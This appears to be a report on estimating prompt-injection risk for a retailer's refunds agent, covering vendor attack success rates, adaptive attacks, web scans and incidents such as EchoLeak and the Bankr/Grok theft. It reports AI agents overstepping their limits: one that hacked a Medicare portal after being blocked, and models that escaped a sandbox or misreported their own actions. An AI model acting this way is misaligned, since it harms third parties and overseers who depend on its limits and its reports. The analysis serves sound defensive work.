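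A coarse scale hides these changes. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) rates the chance of prompt injection through malicious websites at 5 out of 5 for an imaginary research agent, because such attacks have happened and need no access to the system. The rating is reasonable, but it would stay at 5 even if attacks became ten times as common.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), advises organisations to re-evaluate their risk tolerance for AI frequently because threats and defences keep changing. It would be safer to re-evaluate the estimate first, because if a company raises its tolerance every time the threat grows, the tolerance no longer limits anything. Pell could enter a range and a date instead of a single figure, and list the events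 that require a new estimate, such as a published attack on the same model.

### Twenty agents, one model

Risk registers list each risk on its own line, which makes it easy to treat the risks as unrelated. If the retailer runs twenty agents, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss, the expected annual loss is $20,000 (20 × 1% × $100,000), whether or not the agents fail together.

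The chance of a very bad year depends on whether the agents fail independently. If they do, the retailer has an 18% chance of at least one loss in a year and practically no chance of losing the full $2 million. If all twenty use the same model and one attack works on all of them, the retailer has a 1% chance of losing $2 million at once. A board that sees only the total expected loss of $20,000 can't tell these situations apart.

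Ordinary software has this problem too. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through hospitals in England because many of their computers shared a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had already released a patch, so each hospital could have protected itself by installing it. The retailer has no such patch, but it can give the shared model its own register entry, with a limit on the combined loss from all the agents that use it. Buying from a second vendor helps only if attacks on one model tend to fail on the other, and the retailer would need to test this before relying on it.

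### A product the deployer cannot open or hold still

Pell can run a scanner to check which version the order server has and whether the patch is installed, but she has no equivalent for the agent. Megas and colleagues write that AI vulnerabilities tend to be more opaque than those of other computer systems and harder to verify and diagnose, and that some are inherent to the model or its training data. Companies can't read the code of most commercial software either, but the vendor can usually find the faulty lines and confirm that a patch corrects them. The vendor can't do this for prompt injection, because no faulty lines of code cause it.

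The best substitute is to test the agent's behaviour with the tools it will use and the kinds of email it will handle, and to ask for the vendor's test results. PCI SSC recommends logging the inputs and, where possible, the reasoning that led to an output. The retailer should also have ordinary software record every tool call, because GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes described its actions inaccurately in OpenAI's tests.

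A test result applies only to the agent that was tested. Under PCI DSS, an assessor checks compensating controls once a year, and the company must keep them effective between assessments. A vendor may replace a hosted model several times in that year. PCI SSC says that AI systems can also give different outputs for the same input, and that their behaviour can drift as they process more input, including input from attackers.

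The retailer could limit each acceptance to one combination of model version, instructions, tools and stored memory. If any of these changed, the acceptance would lapse until the agent passed the tests again. Where the vendor allows it, the retailer can also stay on one version until it has tested the next. But the newer version may include training against recent attacks, so the tests need to take days, not months.

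### Older risks that never went away

Organisations have lived with permanent weaknesses for a long time, and much of what they learned applies to agents.

Some employees will always believe a well-made fake email. Companies still train staff to spot phishing, but sensible ones no longer depend on that training. They require a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password isn't enough, and have someone phone a supplier before changing its bank details. The same approach suits agents. A deployer can assume that the agent will sometimes obey an attacker, and arrange the business so that this alone doesn't cause a serious loss. PCI SSC advises companies to treat an AI system as a potential "malicious insider" when they analyse threats and rehearse incidents.

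But employees differ, so a message that fools one clerk may make the next one suspicious, and she can warn the others. Copies of an agent all have the same weakness, and they can process thousands of emails before anyone notices. An attacker may also be able to rehearse against the same model in private, which is hard to do with another company's clerks. Agents are easier to test, though, because the retailer can send an agent ten thousand fake emails overnight, and its staff would not tolerate that many.

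Hospitals and factories often keep machines for years after the vendor stops supporting their software. A hospital can put an old scanner on a separate part of the network, let it connect only to the image archive and save up for a replacement. This works because the hospital controls what reaches the scanner. The refunds agent can't be isolated nearly as well, because its job is to read messages from strangers. A new scanner would also come with supported software, but a new agent from a rival vendor would still be open to prompt injection.

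Processor side channels come closest to a flaw that is part of the design. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and carrying them out early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its fast memory, and another program can work out secrets by timing how long data takes to load. After researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks in January 2018, chip makers and software companies blocked particular versions, but researchers kept finding others. Chip makers kept the guessing because computers would be much slower without it.

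The industry responded partly by keeping untrusted code from running next to secrets. Browser makers, for example, moved different websites into separate processes and accepted higher memory use. A deployer can likewise keep secrets away from any agent that reads untrusted text. The comparison is less useful for estimating likelihood. An attack on the refunds agent needs only an email in plain English and can move money, while a Spectre attacker has to run code on the victim's machine and measure tiny timing differences, and gets only data. Public reports of criminals using Spectre are rare.

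### How much risk the AI frameworks allow

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide to managing AI risks of all kinds, does not prescribe a risk tolerance, so a deployer can't take a limit from it. It advises organisations to safely stop developing or using a system when severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent. That covers emergencies, but it doesn't help Pell decide about an agent that will probably lose some money one day.

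The Cyber AI Profile is narrower. Megas and colleagues suggest how urgent each of the 106 outcomes in NIST's general cybersecurity framework is for organisations that use AI. They recommend adding AI risks to formal statements of risk appetite and tolerance, and rate this as a moderate priority for securing AI systems. They suggest no figure, and they let organisations change the priorities to suit their risk tolerance. For including cybersecurity in company-wide risk management, their advice on securing AI is that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". That seems too confident, because a standard exception fits the refunds agent badly.

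The Profile is also unfinished. NIST (2026) reported in May that it had received more than 1,400 comments on the draft and that participants in a January workshop wanted help with company-wide risk management and practical implementation. NIST had planned to release the next draft during 2026.

More detailed guidance on agents is further behind. NIST adapts its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of system through documents called overlays. It proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. On 20 October 2026, it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), after an executive order told US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST still listed both agent overlays as proposals on that date, and the only outline it offered was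 a January discussion draft for predictive AI, a different use case.

Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework does use numbers. It was written by Khoo and Foo of GovTech, the government's technology agency, and Lee of a Singapore university. An organisation lists what its agent can do, identifies the risks that follow, and rates the impact and likelihood of each from 1 to 5. It then sets a minimum for each rating according to its risk appetite, and must apply controls to the risks that reach both. In one hypothetical example, a research agent starts with 38 risks. Minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood leave 10 risks, which call for 17 controls. In another, a more cautious company sets both minimums at 3 for a coding agent and keeps 25 of 48 risks.

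These minimums determine which risks need controls, but not whether the agent is safe enough to use once the controls are in place. Khoo and colleagues say an organisation should assess the residual risk and take further measures if it finds that risk unacceptable, but they let the organisation define "unacceptable".

Using separate minimums for impact and likelihood can also remove the wrong risks. With the research agent's settings, a risk rated 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood stays on the list, while one rated 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood drops off, even though multiplying the ratings gives 12 for the first and 15 for the second. A company that follows the example exactly could therefore spend money on controls for a risk with moderate impact and apply none to one that could be catastrophic.

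## What do published attack success rates tell a deployer?

Ruth Pell might fill in the likelihood line for the refunds agent by looking up how often prompt injection succeeds against the agent's model. Vendors publish these rates in system cards, which report the tests they ran before releasing a model. In Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, attacks succeeded in 0% of browser scenarios, 0.54% of attempts on an agent operating a computer, 3.70% of attempts on a browser agent, and 32.5% of coding scenarios. These figures all describe the same model, so Pell needs to know why they differ before she copies one into the register.

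### How a laboratory arrives at a rate

An *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the agent does what the attacker wants. Anthropic's test of computer use, in which the agent works through a graphical screen as a person would, went roughly like this:

1. The testers prepared 14 scenarios. Each one gives the agent a task and puts an attacker's text somewhere the agent will read it.
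2. They chose an attacker. Shade, a tool from the security firm Gray Swan, combines automated search, reinforcement learning and hints from human experts to improve its attacks as it goes.
3. They gave Shade 200 attempts at each scenario, or 2,800 in all.
4. They ran the test with and without *probes*, which are detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.
5. They counted the successful attempts, and also the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

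Without probes, 0.54% of attempts succeeded when the model used extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before acting. All 15 successes in the 2,800 attempts came in one of the 14 scenarios, so 7.1% of scenarios had a successful attack. In that scenario, 7.5% of attempts succeeded. A company whose agent does a similar job is therefore about fourteen times as exposed as the 0.54% suggests.

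A vendor can also lower the attack success rate by making the agent less useful. An agent that treated every email as an attack would have a rate of 0% but would answer no customers. Anthropic accepted slightly worse results in coding for Claude Opus 4.8 than for its predecessor because it thought the new model better balanced resisting attacks against raising false alarms. Pell should therefore ask how often the agent finished its legitimate tasks in the same test.

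### The newest figures

These are the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking:

| Test | Attacker | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade, trained on earlier models, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios (probes) |
| Computer use | Shade, trained on the test scenarios, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios (probes) |
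| Browser | Attacks by professional testers, 10 attempts per scenario | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios (auto mode) |

*Auto mode* is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards for its browser products. Along with the probes, it uses a second program to block tool calls that look dangerous.

Without safeguards, the rates per attempt are roughly a tenth of those for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released two months earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test.

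Anthropic compared its models with other companies' using Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the firm built with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers. Contestants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios where the harm would be irreversible, such as deleting data or making an unintended payment. The benchmark contains 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. It measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts. That chance was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best-scoring model from another company. It was 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4% and 43.9% for the two less capable versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna.

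Anthropic was comparing its own models with its competitors', but the set-up favoured the competitors in one respect. Anthropic switched off its own additional safeguards and tested the other models through their public services, which may include safeguards of their own. It warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because the contestants had attacked that model while devising the attacks. The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so Pell can't use it to judge either model.

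### What the 31.5% and the 0% refer to

In spring 2026 VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8's browser agent 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. Both figures match Anthropic's card, but they are rates per attempt. Attackers had ten attempts at each scenario, and they succeeded in 62.8% of scenarios without safeguards and 3.9% with them.

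According to the card, professional testers developed the attacks against the previous model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them on Opus 4.8, so VentureBeat's report that the attacker adapted in real time isn't quite right. Anthropic acknowledges that such attacks may miss weaknesses specific to the newer model.

The 31.5% applies to extended thinking. With thinking off, the figure was 17.8%, so Opus 4.8 was easier to attack in the browser when it reasoned first. In coding the opposite was true, and 7.03% of attempts succeeded with thinking compared with 17.44% without. A deployer therefore can't assume that one setting is safer for every job.

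The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes clear that the 0% attack success rate holds only with auto mode on, but its headline gives the model too much of the credit. In Anthropic's table, auto mode also brought Claude Mythos 5 to 0%, although attacks had succeeded against that model in 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards. With auto mode, even Opus 4.8 failed in only one scenario.

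An agent's attack success rate therefore applies to the whole product, including the version of its safeguards. Anthropic reported the same pattern for Opus 4.5 in 2025. Attacks on its browser extension succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A company that builds its own agent on a vendor's model may not get these safeguards. VentureBeat notes that customers who used Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's API got the model without them, so the 0.5% didn't apply to their agents.

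### Trying again

Pell's inbox accepts any number of emails, so she cares about the chance that at least one of many attacks works. As with the server's monthly risk, if *n* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's attack success rates for that model as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The table compares these and some newer results with the formula.

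| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from an earlier Gray Swan test than the others, so the rows don't show progress over time. But the formula's figure is too high in every row.

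The likeliest reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that 63% of scenarios are weak, so that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success, and that the other 37% always hold. The average chance of at least one success is then

0.63 × [1 − (1 − 0.075)ⁿ]

This mixture gives 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly the reported figures. After a hundred attempts, the attacker has broken nearly all the weak scenarios and none of the rest. Other mixtures would fit too, and some of the scenarios that survived might have been broken by the thousandth attempt. But whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the average chance of a break-in.

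This is less reassuring for a company with only one agent. In the example, an agent in a weak scenario has a 54% chance of failing within ten attempts, above the formula's 38%, and an agent in a strong scenario has no chance of failing. Pell won't know which scenario her agent is in until she tests it. If she has to rely on published figures, she should at least use the attack success rate for many attempts.

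Opus 5's results are even more uneven. At a success rate of 0.54% per attempt, the formula predicts that 200 attempts would produce a successful attack in about 9 of the 14 computer-use scenarios, but Shade succeeded in only one. In coding, it predicts successful attacks in 27 of 40 scenarios, and Shade succeeded in 13.

The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success, because it assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to work than the first. A person who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

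### What zero successes can prove

In the browser test with auto mode, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The true rate could still be above zero. If attacks would succeed in a share *p* of all such scenarios, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the largest *p* that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

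This is the *rule of three*, which gives about 2.3% for 129 scenarios. A product that fails in one of every 43 scenarios on average would still have a one in twenty chance of passing this test without a failure. For Opus 4.8, which failed in one scenario, the corresponding limit is about 3.6%, so the test is weak evidence that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 when both run in auto mode.

The ten attempts at each scenario are not independent, so a deployer cannot count them as 1,290 separate trials and claim a limit of 0.23%. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded about 48 times in this test, all in 11 scenarios. In those scenarios, more than four in ten attempts succeeded. Repeating an attempt in the same scenario therefore adds much less information than trying a new scenario.

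The 2.3% figure also holds only if the test scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will meet. Anthropic selected these because they contained strong attacks, so the true rate could be much lower on ordinary web pages. It could also be higher for a kind of attack the testers didn't think of, which the rule doesn't cover however many scenarios the test includes.

Pell can use the same rule to plan her own tests. To show with 95% confidence that attacks succeed in fewer than 0.1% of scenarios, she would need to run about 3,000 scenarios without one successful attack, and the scenarios would have to differ from each other rather than repeat the same fake invoice.

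### Attackers who adapt

The best-known evidence against relying on low attack success rates is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025). The paper describes attacks on twelve recently published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to break its rules. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero.

Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence instead of replaying a fixed list. They used four methods. The first follows the model's gradients, which indicate how a change in the text would affect the answer. The second trains another model by reinforcement learning to write attacks. The third makes many random changes and keeps the ones that help. In the fourth, people look for weaknesses. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of these attacks succeeded.

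The study shows that a near-zero attack success rate may no longer hold once someone makes a serious effort to break the particular defence. Auto mode wasn't among the twelve defences tested, so the study doesn't show that it would fail in the same way. Anthropic cites the paper as a reason not to rely on fixed sets of attacks.

Something similar happened in Anthropic's own coding tests. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had failed every time, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. Anthropic later explained that the standard version of Shade could no longer find successful attacks on its latest models, so it worked with Gray Swan to train a stronger version against Opus 4.6 and older models. With 200 attempts, the new attacker broke Opus 4.7 in 60% of the coding scenarios and Opus 4.8 in 57.5%, both with extended thinking. A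 company that had recorded 0% in its risk register in February would have needed to revisit that figure in May.

One model, Claude Mythos Preview, withstood every attack from the stronger attacker when it used extended thinking. But that robustness didn't carry over to the browser test, where attackers succeeded against it in 14.0% of scenarios without safeguards. Against its successor, Mythos 5, they succeeded in 55%.

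Anthropic fairly points out that its test attackers have advantages that real ones usually lack. They can practise on the test scenarios, and nobody blocks them after repeated failures. A criminal doesn't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and he risks detection with every email. This makes the published rates look pessimistic.

But the same attackers also have a disadvantage. Gray Swan trained the coding attacker only on models earlier than Opus 5. The browser attacks probably come from the collection that testers developed against Opus 4.7, since both cards describe 129 environments and give the same results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards. An attacker who spent a month on Opus 5 in auto mode might find an attack that neither test contains.

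A contest with human attackers would be a better test of this. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a week-long one with prizes for successful attacks on several models whose names were hidden. Anthropic was still setting up the equivalent contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's card. The missing results matter because Anthropic wrote in 2025 that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks.

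### Vendors measure different things

Pell can't choose a vendor just by comparing system cards. VentureBeat compared four vendors in spring 2026 and found no common standard for these tests.

| Vendor | What it tested | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Opus 4.8) | Tool use, coding, computer use and browser, with repeated attempts | Success rates for each, such as 31.5% and 0.5% in the browser |
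| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services | A robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 |
| Google (Gemini 3) | No published injection test | A statement that resistance had increased |
| Meta (Llama) | Its protective software, on a public benchmark of 97 tasks | Attack success cut from 17.6% to 1.75% |

If OpenAI's score is the share of attacks that its model resisted, then 3.7% of attacks succeeded, the same rate as for Opus 5 in the browser without safeguards. The matching rates don't show that the models are equally safe, because OpenAI used known attacks on connectors, while Anthropic used attacks that professional testers had refined in a browser. On the Gray Swan benchmark, where both companies' models faced the same attacks, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 within 15 attempts ten times as often as against Opus 5.

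OpenAI's scores of 0.998 for GPT-5.4 and 0.963 for GPT-5.5 are more useful when compared with each other. If both come from the same test, the share of successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. A company about to upgrade would want to know that, but could easily overlook it when reading the scores.

Publishing more also makes a vendor look worse. Of the four vendors, Anthropic published the highest injection figures that spring, and VentureBeat reasonably counted this in the company's favour. If buyers avoid the vendor with the worst published number, other vendors will learn to publish less.

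### Harm that these rates leave out

Attack success rates for prompt injection don't include cases where an agent oversteps without an attacker. Anthropic measures some of these cases separately. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment meant to contain the agent. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and the agent could solve most tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

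That is a large improvement, but these percentages aren't estimates of how often an agent will overstep at work, where most tasks have a legitimate solution. They also can't be added to the injection rates, because the two tests use different scenarios and count different kinds of failure.

Help Net Security also reports that outputs from Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, included suspicions of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model behaved more carefully when a task looked like a test, the laboratory rates would be too low. Nobody has shown that this happened in the injection tests, but the possibility is another reason for deployers to test agents on material that looks like their ordinary work.

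### Is the problem nearly solved?

Recent results give good reason for optimism. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, attack success rates without safeguards fell to roughly a tenth in three kinds of work. Adding auto mode stopped every browser attack in the test, for three models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who calls Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and finds this more exciting than its other test scores. If attackers need thousands of attempts for each success, many will go back to phishing employees.

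The evidence supports Schneier's (2026) headline, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, better than The Decoder's stronger one. The reported success rate of zero comes from one vendor's test of its own product, using attacks that nobody had adapted to that product. In coding, Shade still succeeded in 4 of 40 scenarios, even with probes. The models also still read instructions and data in a single stream, so the cause of the weakness remains.

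A company that uses Opus 5 in Anthropic's own browser products, with auto mode on, has good reason to think that known kinds of attack will rarely work. The retailer has less reason to think so, because its refunds agent would run with its own tools and perhaps without Anthropic's safeguards. "Nearly solved" may turn out to be right for some products, but finding out would require a long contest in which skilled people attack the finished product for substantial prizes.

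### What Pell can do with the figures

Published rates are most reliable for comparing models in the same test under the same conditions. Pell can reasonably prefer Opus 5 (2.0%) to GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%) for resistance to injection, because the gap is too large to attribute to a detail of the set-up. She shouldn't give much weight to the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 (2.6%).

A deployer can also use the figures to decide when to test again. In computer use with extended thinking, the attack success rate per attempt rose from 0.46% for Opus 4.7 to 7.14% for Opus 4.8. An automatic upgrade would have made each attempt against a company's agent about fifteen times as likely to succeed in that setting. The deployer can learn of such a change from the vendor's card before her own tests are ready.

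High rates deserve more trust than low ones. A successful attack proves that the weakness exists, and other attackers may find it too. When attacks fail, the testers may not have found the right one. If a vendor reports that a fifth of attackers get through on a task like Pell's, she can rule out that configuration without further tests. A reported rate of 0.2% only justifies testing the agent in her own system.

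The register requires an annual likelihood, and none of these figures is one. Suppose the retailer received 1,000 injected emails a year, each as effective as the average attack in Gray Swan's benchmark. Pell would expect two successful attacks a year at Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt, and 31 at Sol's 3.1%. The attempts don't need to be independent for this calculation, but the refunds inbox must be about as hard to attack as the average test scenario. The 1,000 is also invented, because laboratories choose how many attacks to run and can't tell Pell how many she will receive.

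## How often are agents attacked, and what has it cost?

Ruth Pell can take a success rate from a system card, but her register needs an annual loss, which depends on two more numbers:

expected annual loss = attacks per year × share that succeed × average cost of a success

Laboratory tests can help estimate only the middle term, how often attacks succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest with 41 scenarios. It presents the contest's success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single exchange, not as a measure of how often anyone attacks them. For the other two terms, Pell has to rely on scans of the web and a few incidents.

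### What the web scans counted

In April 2026 Google published findings from a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages every month. Google searched for phrases such as "if you are an AI", used its Gemini model to judge whether each one was out of place on its page, and had people check the results. A count of the phrases alone would have been misleading, because most matches were in articles and research papers about prompt injection.

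Most of what remained was not criminal. Some site owners had hidden instructions as pranks, such as telling AI assistants to change their tone. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business or to leave the site alone. Google found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but these mostly looked like experiments by individuals. It saw little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

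The number of malicious pages grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3). But Google's post doesn't give the counts, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google also sells AI agents and security services, so it benefits if customers believe that the threat is growing and that Google can handle it.

For the academic study *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the archive's October 2025 edition for 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as injections, on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The paper's larger total of 15,387 includes results from querying two search engines for the same phrases, so it can't be used to estimate how common injections are. None of the researchers lists a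 security vendor as an employer.

They also worked out who had put each injection on its page:

| Who placed it | Injections | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 |
| Someone who supplies content to the site, such as a job advertiser | 2,124 | 2,058 |
| A user, for example in a comment | 220 | 127 |

The refunds inbox is most like the last row, since any stranger can write to it. In most of the other rows, site owners are addressing the AI programs that visit their sites. The most common instruction in the collection is to return random numbers, which would annoy a company that copies websites but wouldn't steal anything.

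Khodayari and colleagues then tested the injections on 13 models summarising a page. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the models also received the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Both scans could easily miss a skilled attacker because they search for known phrases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test emails misled agents by citing a company policy and contained no such phrase. Neither scan covers email, and Google's leaves out most social media.

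Security companies have also published cases. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, described injections on live websites in March 2026, including the first it had seen that was meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten whose aims include financial fraud and stealing access keys. Both firms sell protection against such attacks. Their cases are good evidence that people publish malicious instructions, but ten cases found by searching for them don't show how common such attacks are.

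News reports sometimes misstate what these counts measure. AI News (2026) attributed to Google the claim that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", but Google had counted pages containing instructions, not agents that obeyed them. Even so, the threat may be growing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

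### From web pages to an inbox

Suppose the retailer receives 50,000 emails a year. If injections were as rare in those emails as they are on the web, Pell would expect 0.4 a year. If one email in 1,000 contained an injection, which is purely a guess, she would expect 50.

| | Opus 5 (0.2% per attempt) | GPT-5.6 Sol (3.1% per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 attacks a year | 0.0008 successes a year | 0.012 successes a year |
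| 50 attacks a year | 0.1 successes a year | 1.6 successes a year |

The figures range from one successful attack in about 1,200 years to three every two years. The choice of model changes the result by a factor of about 15, and the number of attacks, which Pell knows least about, changes it by a factor of more than 100.

The web's rate is almost certainly too low for her inbox. An instruction on a web page can reach any program that visits, while someone who writes to a refunds department wants money from this particular retailer. Attempts are also cheap. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test that their security company, Blue41, ran on a Dutch bank's app. They sent a customer €0.02 with an injection in the payment description. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, it could deliver a convincing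 phishing message. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost €20. Email is even cheaper, and one person could send 40 injected emails in an afternoon, as many as she would receive in a century at the web's rate.

Pell can get a better estimate by adapting Google's three steps to the emails she receives each month. Searching last year's emails would give her only a minimum, because nobody had a reason to send attacks before the retailer had an agent.

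### EchoLeak and its successor

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word and other office programs, with access to its user's emails, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security discovered that an outsider could steal this material by sending the user an email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Copilot read an email in the background, followed the instructions hidden in it, collected internal data and concealed where the instructions had come from. The user didn't have to click anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the data left the company in a web request that the attacker could observe.

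Microsoft took five months to repair the flaw. It tried a fix in April, found related problems in May and finished in June, when it said the flaw had not affected customers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public record of the flaw, includes an assessment by the US cyber security agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment on 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public. The record supports Microsoft's account, but victims could easily have missed an attack that hides its own origin.

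A vulnerability's severity score can depend on who assigns it. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3, which is critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, which is high. The retailer's deadlines allow 14 days for a critical vulnerability and 30 days for a high one, although in this case customers had nothing to install because Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers.

Microsoft's patch fixed that specific vulnerability but not the broader class it belongs to. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that a lasting fix would require redesigning how agents are built. In June 2026, researchers at Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another way to steal data through Copilot. The Next Web reports that it combined three bugs and could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Microsoft patched SearchLeak as well.

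### Two thefts from Bankr

Criminals have stolen money through agents, though the best-documented cases involve cryptocurrency rather than ordinary companies' back offices. Bankr is a service that trades cryptocurrency in response to plain-language commands, including posts on the social network X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok, xAI's chatbot, had one of those accounts.

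In early May 2026 a thief sent Grok's wallet a membership token. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* explains that this token let the wallet do more. The thief then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message. Grok's public reply contained a transfer order, and Bankr's bot treated it as a command from the wallet's owner and sent out tokens worth about $200,000. This was a confused deputy attack, since the thief had no right to move the money but used Grok's account, which did. The theft was easy to see afterwards because both the reply and the transfer were public.

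An earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored Grok's replies, but the developers did not carry that safeguard over to the latest version, according to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*. Bankr restored the block and advised people who run wallets for agents to switch on other protections, such as lists of approved network addresses. A Bankr developer said 80% of the money had been returned.

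That fix was narrow and may not have worked for long. On 20 May, reports appeared that thieves had emptied more Bankr wallets. Bankr confirmed losses from 14 wallets, and The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* puts the total at $170,000 or more. Bankr stopped the affected systems and promised to compensate users in full. The Merkle again blames the bot's trust in Grok, but this explanation is less certain than the reported losses because it comes from a reply by Bankr's own bot, which a security researcher quoted on X.

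### The agent that broke into a Medicare portal

The next incident involved no attacker. OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research public spending on medicine. The agent had internet access and ended up at a website where Medicare, Australia's health insurance programme, publishes statistics for researchers.

When the site blocked access to some of the information, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public page, without a password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor".

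The delay caused more anger than the damage did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises documents that the government tabled in parliament in November, and these give a fairly exact timeline.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
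| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

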